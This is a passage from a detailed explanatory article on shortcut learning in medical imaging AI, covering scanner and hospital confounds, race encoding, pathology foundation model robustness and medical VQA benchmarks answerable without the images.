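Winkler, Sies and colleagues later tested the idea by superimposing scale bars, which are like printed rulers, on close-up images of moles and melanomas. Four of the bars reduced a neural network's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flagged every harmless mole as a melanoma. Two bars also lowered the AUC, in one case to 0.52, which is barely better than guessing. Nauta and colleagues found a few lesions in the ISIC images whose cancer score dropped when software painted over ruler marks. They cite earlier work that found such marks more often beside malignant lesions.

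These results make Novoa's account more believable because they show that rulers and scale bars can affect a skin-cancer model, but they don't show how strongly the Stanford network depended on rulers. The effect also varied with the design of the scale bar, so a result for one ruler may not hold for another.

### Letters and markers on X-rays

Most X-rays have letters or metal markers on them that show the left or right side of the body or identify the person who took the image. Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators studied whether networks use these markers to detect abnormal bones and joints. According to Physics World, they trained three networks using 40,561 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders from the MURA dataset. One learned from the original images, another from images with a black box over the markers, and the third from the markers alone.

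The network trained on markers alone had an AUC of 0.638. Its input contained no bones, so the markers must have differed somehow between normal and abnormal images. The study didn't establish why. Perhaps some staff or X-ray rooms had their own markers and received more injured patients than others.

A network's success on the markers alone doesn't show that it will use them when the bones are visible, and the same limit applies to the background-only pictures of Xiao and colleagues. To investigate this, a radiologist inspected heat maps for 500 test images. Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. They emphasised the markers in 89% of cases with the original images, and bones and other anatomy in 91% once the markers were covered.

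The accuracy figures suggest a weaker effect. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.844 for the network trained on original images to 0.857 for the one trained on covered images. It should have fallen if markers had been responsible for much of the first network's success. The markers may have drawn a strong response from the network without changing many of its answers. A heat map shows which parts of an image a network's output is sensitive to, but not how many diagnoses would change if a marker were removed.

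The two networks were also trained on different images. With the markers covered, the second network could have learned more about the bones, so we can't tell from its score how the first would have performed without markers. A more direct test would keep the first network unchanged and swap the markers between normal and abnormal X-rays. If its answers changed with the markers, that would show it relied on them as clearly as the ink did.

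## Hospital, scanner and patient signals spread through the whole image

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a letter or a metal marker can cover it with a black box, but this doesn't work for cues that are spread through the whole image. Each hospital has its own scanners, settings and image software, which affect brightness, contrast and sharpness throughout the image. A patient's age, sex and build can also be visible in many parts of an X-ray. Networks can detect all of these cues, and any that correlate with a disease in the training data can become a shortcut.

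### Pneumonia at three institutions

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUCs for pneumonia.

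| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the first two networks did significantly worse at the other's hospital than at its own. Their scores in Indiana were also lower, but not significantly. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

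The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. The combined AUC can be higher because many of the pairs of images it compares contain one image from each hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH. A network that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image will therefore rank most of these mixed pairs correctly.

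Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone, without looking at them, gives an AUC of 0.861. The formula for the drain-only model gives the same answer. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the others did, so the AUC is

0.5 + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86

A network can use this shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of the Indiana images.

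### The metal token

In the study by Zech and colleagues, the heat maps that highlight a metal token, a left-or-right marker in the corner of the X-ray, came from the network trained to identify the hospital, not from a pneumonia detector. Zech and colleagues say only that models can use such features to predict disease indirectly when the features are correlated with it. The study is nevertheless often cited for the token. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020), for example, cites it as finding that models can learn to detect pneumonia from differences in text on the images.

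The network that identified the hospital could probably also have done so easily with the token in the corner covered. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each and calculated how strongly each region pointed to NIH. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such regions. These counts may overstate how widely the signal is spread, because the network's value for each region also depends on the surrounding pixels.

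### Changing the prevalence on purpose

To test whether pneumonia detectors rely on which hospital an image came from, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. They kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
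|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the division became more uneven, the network did better on new patients from the same two hospitals and worse in Indiana, where the difference between those hospitals was no help. This is the study's best evidence of a shortcut, because the hospitals, the network design and the number of patients stayed the same. The gap between the internal and external scores was significant for all four uneven sets but not for the balanced one. The decline in the Indiana scores is less certain because Indiana had so few cases.

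With the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three, although the prevalence in its training data was very uneven. The larger and more varied training set may have helped more than the shortcut hurt. The clearest harm was that a developer who saw only the internal AUC of 0.931 would have overestimated how well the network would perform elsewhere.

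Pneumonia prevalence differed for at least two reasons. Most Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of very ill inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, so a network that learned to recognise Mount Sinai images was partly learning how they were labelled.

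Training on images from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the hospital stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so the make of the machine could help predict it. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images afterwards.

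### What remained of a fracture detector

The matching experiment by Badgeley and colleagues shows how far a detector can depend on signals like these. Their 23,557 hip X-rays also came from Mount Sinai, and about 3% showed a fracture. They tried to predict 20 facts from the image alone: the fracture, five patient traits and 14 details of hospital procedure. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.98 for its manufacturer, but only 0.78 for the fracture itself. (*SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents a tool for finding shortcuts, says that the scanner's identity predicted fractures perfectly. The perfect result was for recognising the scanner from the image.)

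The hospital's procedural records predicted fractures better than the X-rays did. A model using only the records reached an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve it.

The fracture detector's AUC fell to 0.67 when the test patients with and without fractures had similar traits and symptoms. Badgeley and colleagues then also matched the patients on hospital procedure, pairing each fracture X-ray with the fracture-free X-ray whose records were most similar. The AUC fell to 0.52, no better than guessing.

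The design of the detector probably contributed to this result. The researchers used a network trained on everyday photographs and didn't retrain it on X-rays. They shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, reduced the network's output to ten numbers and fitted a simple classifier to them. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. A faint fracture line may hardly have affected them, which would have left the classifier with little information beyond the scanner and other broad features.

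Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger hip-fracture network from Adelaide, built by Gale and colleagues. Its AUC was 0.99 whether or not the patients were matched. Gale's team used twice as many training images, and a much larger share of them showed fractures. They also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Adelaide data had fewer recorded facts to match on, so the test was less demanding. Even so, it seems that the network relied little on the context because its images showed the fracture clearly.

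### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers built detectors using X-rays of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this approach. Their 408 positive images came from a public collection of images gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negatives came from the 112,120 images in the NIH collection.

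They call this "near worst-case" confounding. In the pneumonia data, most Mount Sinai patients didn't have the disease and a few NIH patients did. A network that relied only on the hospital would get these patients wrong, so training gave it some incentive to use other features. The COVID-19 data had no such cases, so every systematic difference between the two collections, such as the style of the markers or the way patients stood, predicted the label perfectly. A network trained in the standard way would probably rely on whichever cue was easiest to detect.

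The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources. On X-rays from Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the images all came from the same region and were published by the same research team. These networks also did well on Spanish test images and poorly on the others. The Spanish positives and negatives still came from separate collections made at different times, with all the negatives from one hospital and the positives from several.

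The researchers checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop. Simpler models had the same problem. The two sources might also have defined the disease differently, since scientific papers tend to print striking examples, whereas a Spanish patient could have a positive lab test but a normal X-ray. But the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the image.

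Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The team also trained networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks altered the markers and the brightness of the borders, but also the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19. The training data therefore contained the real sign as well as the shortcuts.

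The team then ran the direct test missing from the study of markers on bone X-rays. They kept the network fixed and swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 in the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million in the negative one (calculated from the reported changes in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These results come from single images, so they show that the network responded to markers and positioning but don't give the average effect.

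A good result at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex at hospitals they weren't trained on. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both the old and the new hospital, a network could use sex to predict the disease at both. The researchers conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the networks' remaining performance in Spain came from cues such as sex.

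### Contrast and sharpness

Cropping an X-ray to the lungs removes markers and borders, but other researchers had found that shortcuts remained in COVID-19 images cropped this way. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) investigated two likely shortcuts, contrast and sharpness. These shortcuts are hard to remove because disease also appears in an X-ray as a change in contrast.

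Zhang and colleagues built networks that could detect only these differences. They randomly split 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings into two halves, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained the networks to tell the halves apart. Since none of the images showed disease, the networks had to learn to detect the alteration.

The researchers also tested these classifiers on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health, where the positives and negatives came from the same hospitals over the same period. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56, so the classifiers could barely distinguish infected from uninfected patients. When the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, the classifiers separated the groups perfectly. This suggests that the classifiers weren't responding to COVID-19 itself.

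On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the sharpness detective separated positives from negatives with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective did so with an AUC of 0.81. On three other collections, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The researchers then compared ordinary COVID-19 detectors trained on COVIDx with ones trained on the Henry Ford images.

| Trained on | Own test images | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV (Spain) | MIDRC (several institutions) |
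|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who relied on internal tests would have chosen the COVIDx network, which was much worse everywhere else. An AUC of 0.78 may be close to the best that a chest X-ray allows for this task, since some infected patients have clear lungs. If so, a perfect score should have been a warning. The experiment doesn't show how much of the perfect score came from contrast and sharpness, because COVIDx could contain other shortcuts.

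The contrast detective also separated real X-rays from computer-generated ones almost perfectly, although the generated images looked convincing. Using generated images to make up for a shortage of images from healthy or diseased patients could therefore introduce a new shortcut.

According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading the scans, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

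### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which no radiologist would look for in an X-ray. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. An announcement from the researchers' institution, Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, says the networks reached "surprising levels of accuracy". *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) describes the accuracy for beans as moderate. Both can be right, because any accuracy clearly better than guessing is surprising for this task.

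The researchers' explanation is that networks rely on differences between clinical sites and their X-ray equipment. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose two clinics each X-ray 100 people, and 60 people at the first avoid beer but only 30 at the second. A network that recognises the clinic and gives everyone at the first a higher score has an AUC of

0.5 + (60/90 − 40/110)/2 = 0.65

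The model reaches its score without any information about an individual's drinking. Age, sex and body weight could add to the score, because they affect both knees and diets. A person who knew which clinic had taken each X-ray could make the same predictions, so *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* goes too far when it says the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding.

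Hill and colleagues tried to remove the differences, with little success. ZME Science reports that hidden patterns survived extensive preprocessing of the images. In the announcement, Hill says a network prevented from learning one such element "will instead learn another it previously ignored". The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

The collection of knee X-rays used to predict who drinks beer is also widely used in arthritis research. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) found that 32 of 33 studies of how knee arthritis progresses had trained their models on it. If models can use signs of site and equipment to predict diet, they might also use them to predict whose arthritis will get worse, and a test on the same collection wouldn't reveal this.

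In *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* (2025), a model trained on the collection predicted progression with an AUC of 0.808 on held-out images and 0.709 on 274 cases from another hospital. Its sensitivity fell from 91.8% to 72.2%, while its specificity hardly changed. Shortcuts could explain the drop, but so could differences between the patients.

### Recorded race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can tell a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists generally believe they themselves can't do. The study used self-reported race, treated as a social category rather than a biological one, and included only Asian, Black and White patients. On chest X-rays, the AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals whose images the networks hadn't been trained on. They were up to 0.96 for chest CT scans and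 0.81 for mammograms.

To look for an explanation, the researchers then tried to predict race from other facts about the patients and compared the results with those from the images.

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build combined | up to 0.65 |

None of these predicted nearly as well as the image. Networks also did well when Gichoya and colleagues removed the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, and when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. But when they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. The mix of diseases may therefore contribute more than the table suggests, although balancing the data could have affected training in other ways.

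The researchers couldn't trace the information about race to any one part of the image. In most cases, a network that saw only one ninth of a chest X-ray did almost as well as one that saw all of it. Filtering out everything but the finest detail left images that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise as X-rays, yet the networks still identified race. Even with images of 4 by 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance. There is no obvious way to crop or blur out a signal like this without also losing the signs of disease.

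The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at another institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't transfer well. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

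### Encoding a trait and using it

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their results show that the images contain this information. The results don't show that a network trained to detect pneumonia retains it, or that the diagnosis depends on it. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish any new disparities, but they also write that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race. Their experiments don't support this claim, which they base on earlier studies that found unequal performance, and unequal performance can have other causes.

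A network encodes a trait if someone can recover the trait from the values the network computes inside. It uses the trait if its answer would change when only that information changed. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers: h, which measures haze in the lungs, and a, which rises with the patient's age. It then computes a score for pneumonia:

score = w₁ × h + w₂ × a

Anyone who knows the value of a can estimate the patient's age, so the network encodes age whatever the weights are. If w₂ is zero, however, age has no effect on the score. Real networks compute hundreds or thousands of such numbers, and each may mix several traits, but the same distinction between encoding a trait and using it applies.

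In their hip study, Badgeley and colleagues identified the scanner perfectly from the output of a network trained only on everyday photographs. The network had never been trained to diagnose, so it couldn't have been using the scanner for diagnosis.

Using a patient trait isn't always a mistake, as the example of age and hip fractures showed, but it can leave one group with more of the errors.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained networks to find disease in chest X-rays, then tested how strongly the networks encoded a patient's race, sex or age. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer to predict one of these traits. More accurate predictions meant that the network encoded the trait more strongly. They also measured the fairness gap, which for most diseases is the difference between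 two groups in the share of sick patients the network misses. Between age groups, the gap was as large as 30 percentage points.

Networks that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation (1 would be perfect) ranged from 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs to 0.82 for age and the label "no finding". This would be expected if networks used the traits as shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that they did. The networks differed in their training settings, which could have affected encoding and fairness separately. Gaps could also arise because a disease is harder to see in one group.

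Deliberately changing the data gives better evidence. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) used X-rays in which patients with fluid around the lungs were on average about three years older than those without. The researchers removed some images to widen the gap to 11.2 years. Networks trained on the remaining images encoded age more strongly, although their task was still to find the fluid. This suggests that networks retain more information about a trait when it helps predict the label. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and the models fairer, but the alterations could also have improved fairness in other ways.

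### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues could often close the fairness gap within one collection, with little loss of AUC, by using training methods designed to do so. But for the label "no finding", as the gap in errors between groups shrank, the reliability of the networks' probabilities tended to differ more between them. A score of 30%, for instance, might correspond to different actual rates in old and young patients. Some conflict of this kind is hard to avoid if a trait carries real information about disease.

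The improvement in fairness also didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues trained networks on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on others, for 16 combinations of disease and trait. Networks with a higher AUC on the original collection consistently had a higher AUC on the others, but the pattern for fairness was inconsistent. For fluid around the lungs and age, fairness on the original collection was strongly correlated with fairness on the others (0.98). In five of the 16 combinations, though, the correlation was negative, so networks that were fairer on the original collection tended to be less fair on the others. In three more it was positive but weak.

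One likely reason is that the link between a trait and a disease differs from place to place, so a correction fitted to one hospital's patients can be wrong for another's. Yang and colleagues found that the models that stayed fairest at new sites were often those that encoded the least demographic information. A developer can measure how much of this information a model encodes before it is used at other hospitals.

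## Large pretrained models and models that answer questions about scans

Most of the networks described so far were trained for one task on images from one or two sources. Developers now often start with a pretrained model, also called a foundation model, which has learned from a large and varied collection, and adapt it with a small set of labelled images. There are good reasons to expect such a model to rely less on context. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues that models of tissue slides should be less affected by differences between laboratories, because their pretraining images come from many laboratories. Pretraining on slides also usually needs no diagnostic labels, so at that stage the model cannot learn to link a scanner with a label.

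However, training on unlabelled images doesn't make a model discard information about the scanner either, since scanners account for much of the variation between images. The small labelled set can then introduce a misleading link between scanner and disease. A large collection can also contain misleading links. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, has slides from more than 140 institutions, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each code for a slide's source stands for one institution and one type of cancer. If an institution contributed only one type, a model can identify the cancer by recognising the institution.

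### Comparing the pull of tissue and hospital

Laboratories differ in how they cut thin slices of tissue, stain them and scan them. A pretrained model converts each small patch of a scanned slide into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two patches are neighbours if their embeddings are similar. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, January 2025) uses these neighbours to measure whether the tissue or the hospital influences the embeddings more.

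They took 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch. Their robustness index, with both counts added up over all the patches, is

neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

An index above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the centre on which patches are close together. Of the ten models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below its predecessor Phikon (0.84). A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time.

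This shows that the embeddings encode the centre. De Jong and colleagues also found that the centre contributed to errors. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When it misclassified a breast or colon patch, they checked which centres the neighbours with the wrong type came from. If the centre made no difference, 20% of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

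The index has a weakness, because a neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre adds to both counts. Suppose 20 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both, 10 share only the cancer type, 15 share only the centre and 5 share neither. The index is 30/35, or 0.86. A later version counts only the neighbours that share exactly one of the two:

10 / (10 + 15) = 0.40

This version runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to 1 on the original scale. Like a test on misaligned cases, it uses only neighbours that match the patch in either tissue or hospital, but not both. A patch with no such neighbours doesn't affect the score.

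### PathoROB and the effect of scale

The newer index is part of PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD says in its announcement that all 20 models tested had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. BIFOLD describes one case in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

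Scale seems to help. According to PANDA-PLUS-Bench, models with more pretraining data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). BIFOLD reports that the best results came from larger models with more diverse data and from models that also learned from text. But these explanations are hard to separate because the models differ in several ways at once. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo, 2025) reports that Virchow2 did well although 85% of its pretraining slides came from one institution.

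Meseguer and colleagues compared eight models on 621 slides of skin tumours from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. They scored how strongly each model separated the slides by hospital, from about 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (separate clusters). KEEP, which was trained on about a million patches paired with text, had the lowest score, 0.028. Several models trained on 15 to 190 times as many patches, but without text, separated the hospitals more. Text may help because people describing a slide are more likely to mention the tissue than the scanner. But training with text is not sufficient, since PLIP was trained on images and captions from Twitter and had the highest score, 0.686.

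In July 2026, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues reported in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that fine-tuning could raise the index without retraining models from scratch. They fine-tuned ten models, and the average PathoROB score rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows six of the models, with separate results for Camelyon, the part of PathoROB that contains lymph node images from five Dutch centres.

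| Model | PathoROB average: before | after | Camelyon: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.478 | 0.907 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |

Phikon-v2 originally did much worse on Camelyon than the averages suggest. Its score of 0.019 means that among neighbours sharing either the diagnosis or the centre, but not both, 98% shared the centre. The results also depend on the choice of slides. UNI2-h fell short of the halfway mark in the 2025 test but was well above it on PathoROB.

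None of the five Dutch centres contributed to the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar hospitals. The fine-tuning also didn't make the models less useful for other tasks. For example, the average score on a set of slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours, rose from 54.9 to 56.6, which suggests that the models didn't need the hospital signal to do well on them.

Waiv, a company that released two of the improved models, did the fine-tuning, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* notes that as of September 2026 the preprint didn't explain the method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* fully describes its own method, which uses tissue stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Training pulls together the embeddings of the same spot under two different conditions and pushes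 apart those of different spots. All the candidates for a match have the same stain and scanner, so the model can't use either to find the right one.

This raised the PathoROB scores of all seven models in the experiment, to between 0.84 and 0.91. These scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep. But the models also became better at matching spots across scanners they hadn't seen in training. They found the right patch among 256 candidates at least 99% of the time, up from 75 to 98%.

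A model with a high index can still carry information about the hospital. BIFOLD reports that a classifier using any of the 20 original models, including those with high scores, could identify the hospital 88 to 98% of the time. If nearly all the cancers in a small labelled set came from one hospital, a classifier built on a high-scoring model could still learn to predict cancer from the hospital.

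### Probes inside a chest X-ray model

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) investigated where shortcuts might arise in the image network of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest images and medical text. They kept the network fixed and attached 17 probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a disease from what the network has computed up to that point. Sixteen follow successive blocks of the network, and the last one gives the final answer.

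Pedersen and colleagues then plotted the average confidence of each probe, defined as the distance of its probability from 0.5. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, noise spread across the whole image had raised confidence in the early blocks, while a coloured square had raised it in the later ones. They therefore expected drains to affect confidence in the later blocks and differences between scanners to affect it in the early ones.

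For collapsed lungs in the CXR14 collection, confidence stayed low until the 13th block, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung but stayed below 0.25 for those without. Among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher for those with a drain. The researchers consider this consistent with the model using drains as a shortcut.

The evidence is weaker than it may seem. The edge of a collapsed lung is also confined to one part of the image, so a network that recognised the disease itself could produce the same late rise. Confidence also rose in patients without drains. The difference among patients without the disease is more suggestive, but confidence is measured as distance from 0.5, so probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 count as equally confident. The curves therefore don't show whether a drain made the probe more confident that the lung had collapsed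 or that it hadn't.

The final AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in CheXNet. Another network produced the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images Pedersen and colleagues inspected showed a drain despite being labeled "no drain". Such labeling errors could hide part of a real difference. The paper also cites an earlier test in which MedCLIP and five similar models all did better on X-rays with drains.

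The team also used PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital with scanners from two manufacturers. For collapsed lungs, confidence jumped at the third block, as the researchers expected for a scanner shortcut. But only 82 of the 21,770 test images showed a collapsed lung, and only four of those came from one of the two makes of scanner, which is too few to establish a pattern. The images from that scanner also have an "R" marker in the corner, which could act as a separate cue.

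The same collection had 1,866 test images positive for enlarged hearts, and for these the curves for the two scanners were similar, with no clear sign of a shortcut. The only apparent scanner effect was in the comparison with the fewest cases.

### Benchmarks that models can pass without the scan

Some pretrained models answer written questions about an image. The question is part of the context and can give away the answer. For example, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is a fracture before the model processes any pixels. Models can also learn which answers are common for each kind of question, much as captioning models learn which objects usually appear together in everyday photographs.

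*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) tested how accurately models could answer questions about images from the text alone. Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) answered the questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, once with the images and once without. The prompts were otherwise identical and referred to an image even when none was provided. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images.

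This percentage is hard to interpret because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model were right 70% of the time with the images and guessed at random without them, it would keep 71% of its accuracy without any help from the wording. The other two medical benchmarks have five answer options, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of three models on them. The middle column is calculated from the numbers of correct answers, and the last column refers to a reduced set of questions explained below.

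| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Reduced set, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

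All the scores without images are well above chance, so the text helps a lot, but the effect differs between models. Asadi and colleagues write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA seem to contradict this. The model scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. The counts may come from a different run.

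ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A small language model (3 billion parameters) that can't process images was trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models tested, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The small model had an advantage over the radiologists because it was trained on questions written in the same way as the test questions. The test was in-distribution, so any pattern in the wording of the questions and wrong options that helped the model in training would also have helped it on the test. The result is strong evidence that the benchmark contains such patterns. It is weak evidence about who would read a new X-ray better, because the small model couldn't read X-rays.

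A common way to find benchmark questions that are too easy is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this misses many of them. GPT-5.1 was less accurate in most categories of question when they told it to guess than when they left out the image without comment. They suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image draws on patterns it doesn't use when guessing. It may also put less effort into a guess. Either way, a question that a model gets wrong when told to guess may still be answerable from its wording.

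The models may have memorized some of the correct answers, since the benchmarks are public and could have been in their training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy when it was given no images, which fits this explanation.

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean:

1. Give every model in the comparison all the questions without images, and without mentioning that they are missing.
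2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

This removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, and the accuracies on what was left are in the last column of the table. The procedure doesn't require anyone to work out why a question was answerable. However, it also removes questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on

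1 − 0.8³ = 49%

of the questions, so a benchmark with no clues in its wording would still lose about half of them. The remaining questions are also likely to be harder than average, or to have wording that points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues caution that the new scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Even the comparisons can be uncertain. GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on the reduced MedXpertQA-MM, but by only 2 points on 514 questions.

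### Whether models ignore the scans they receive

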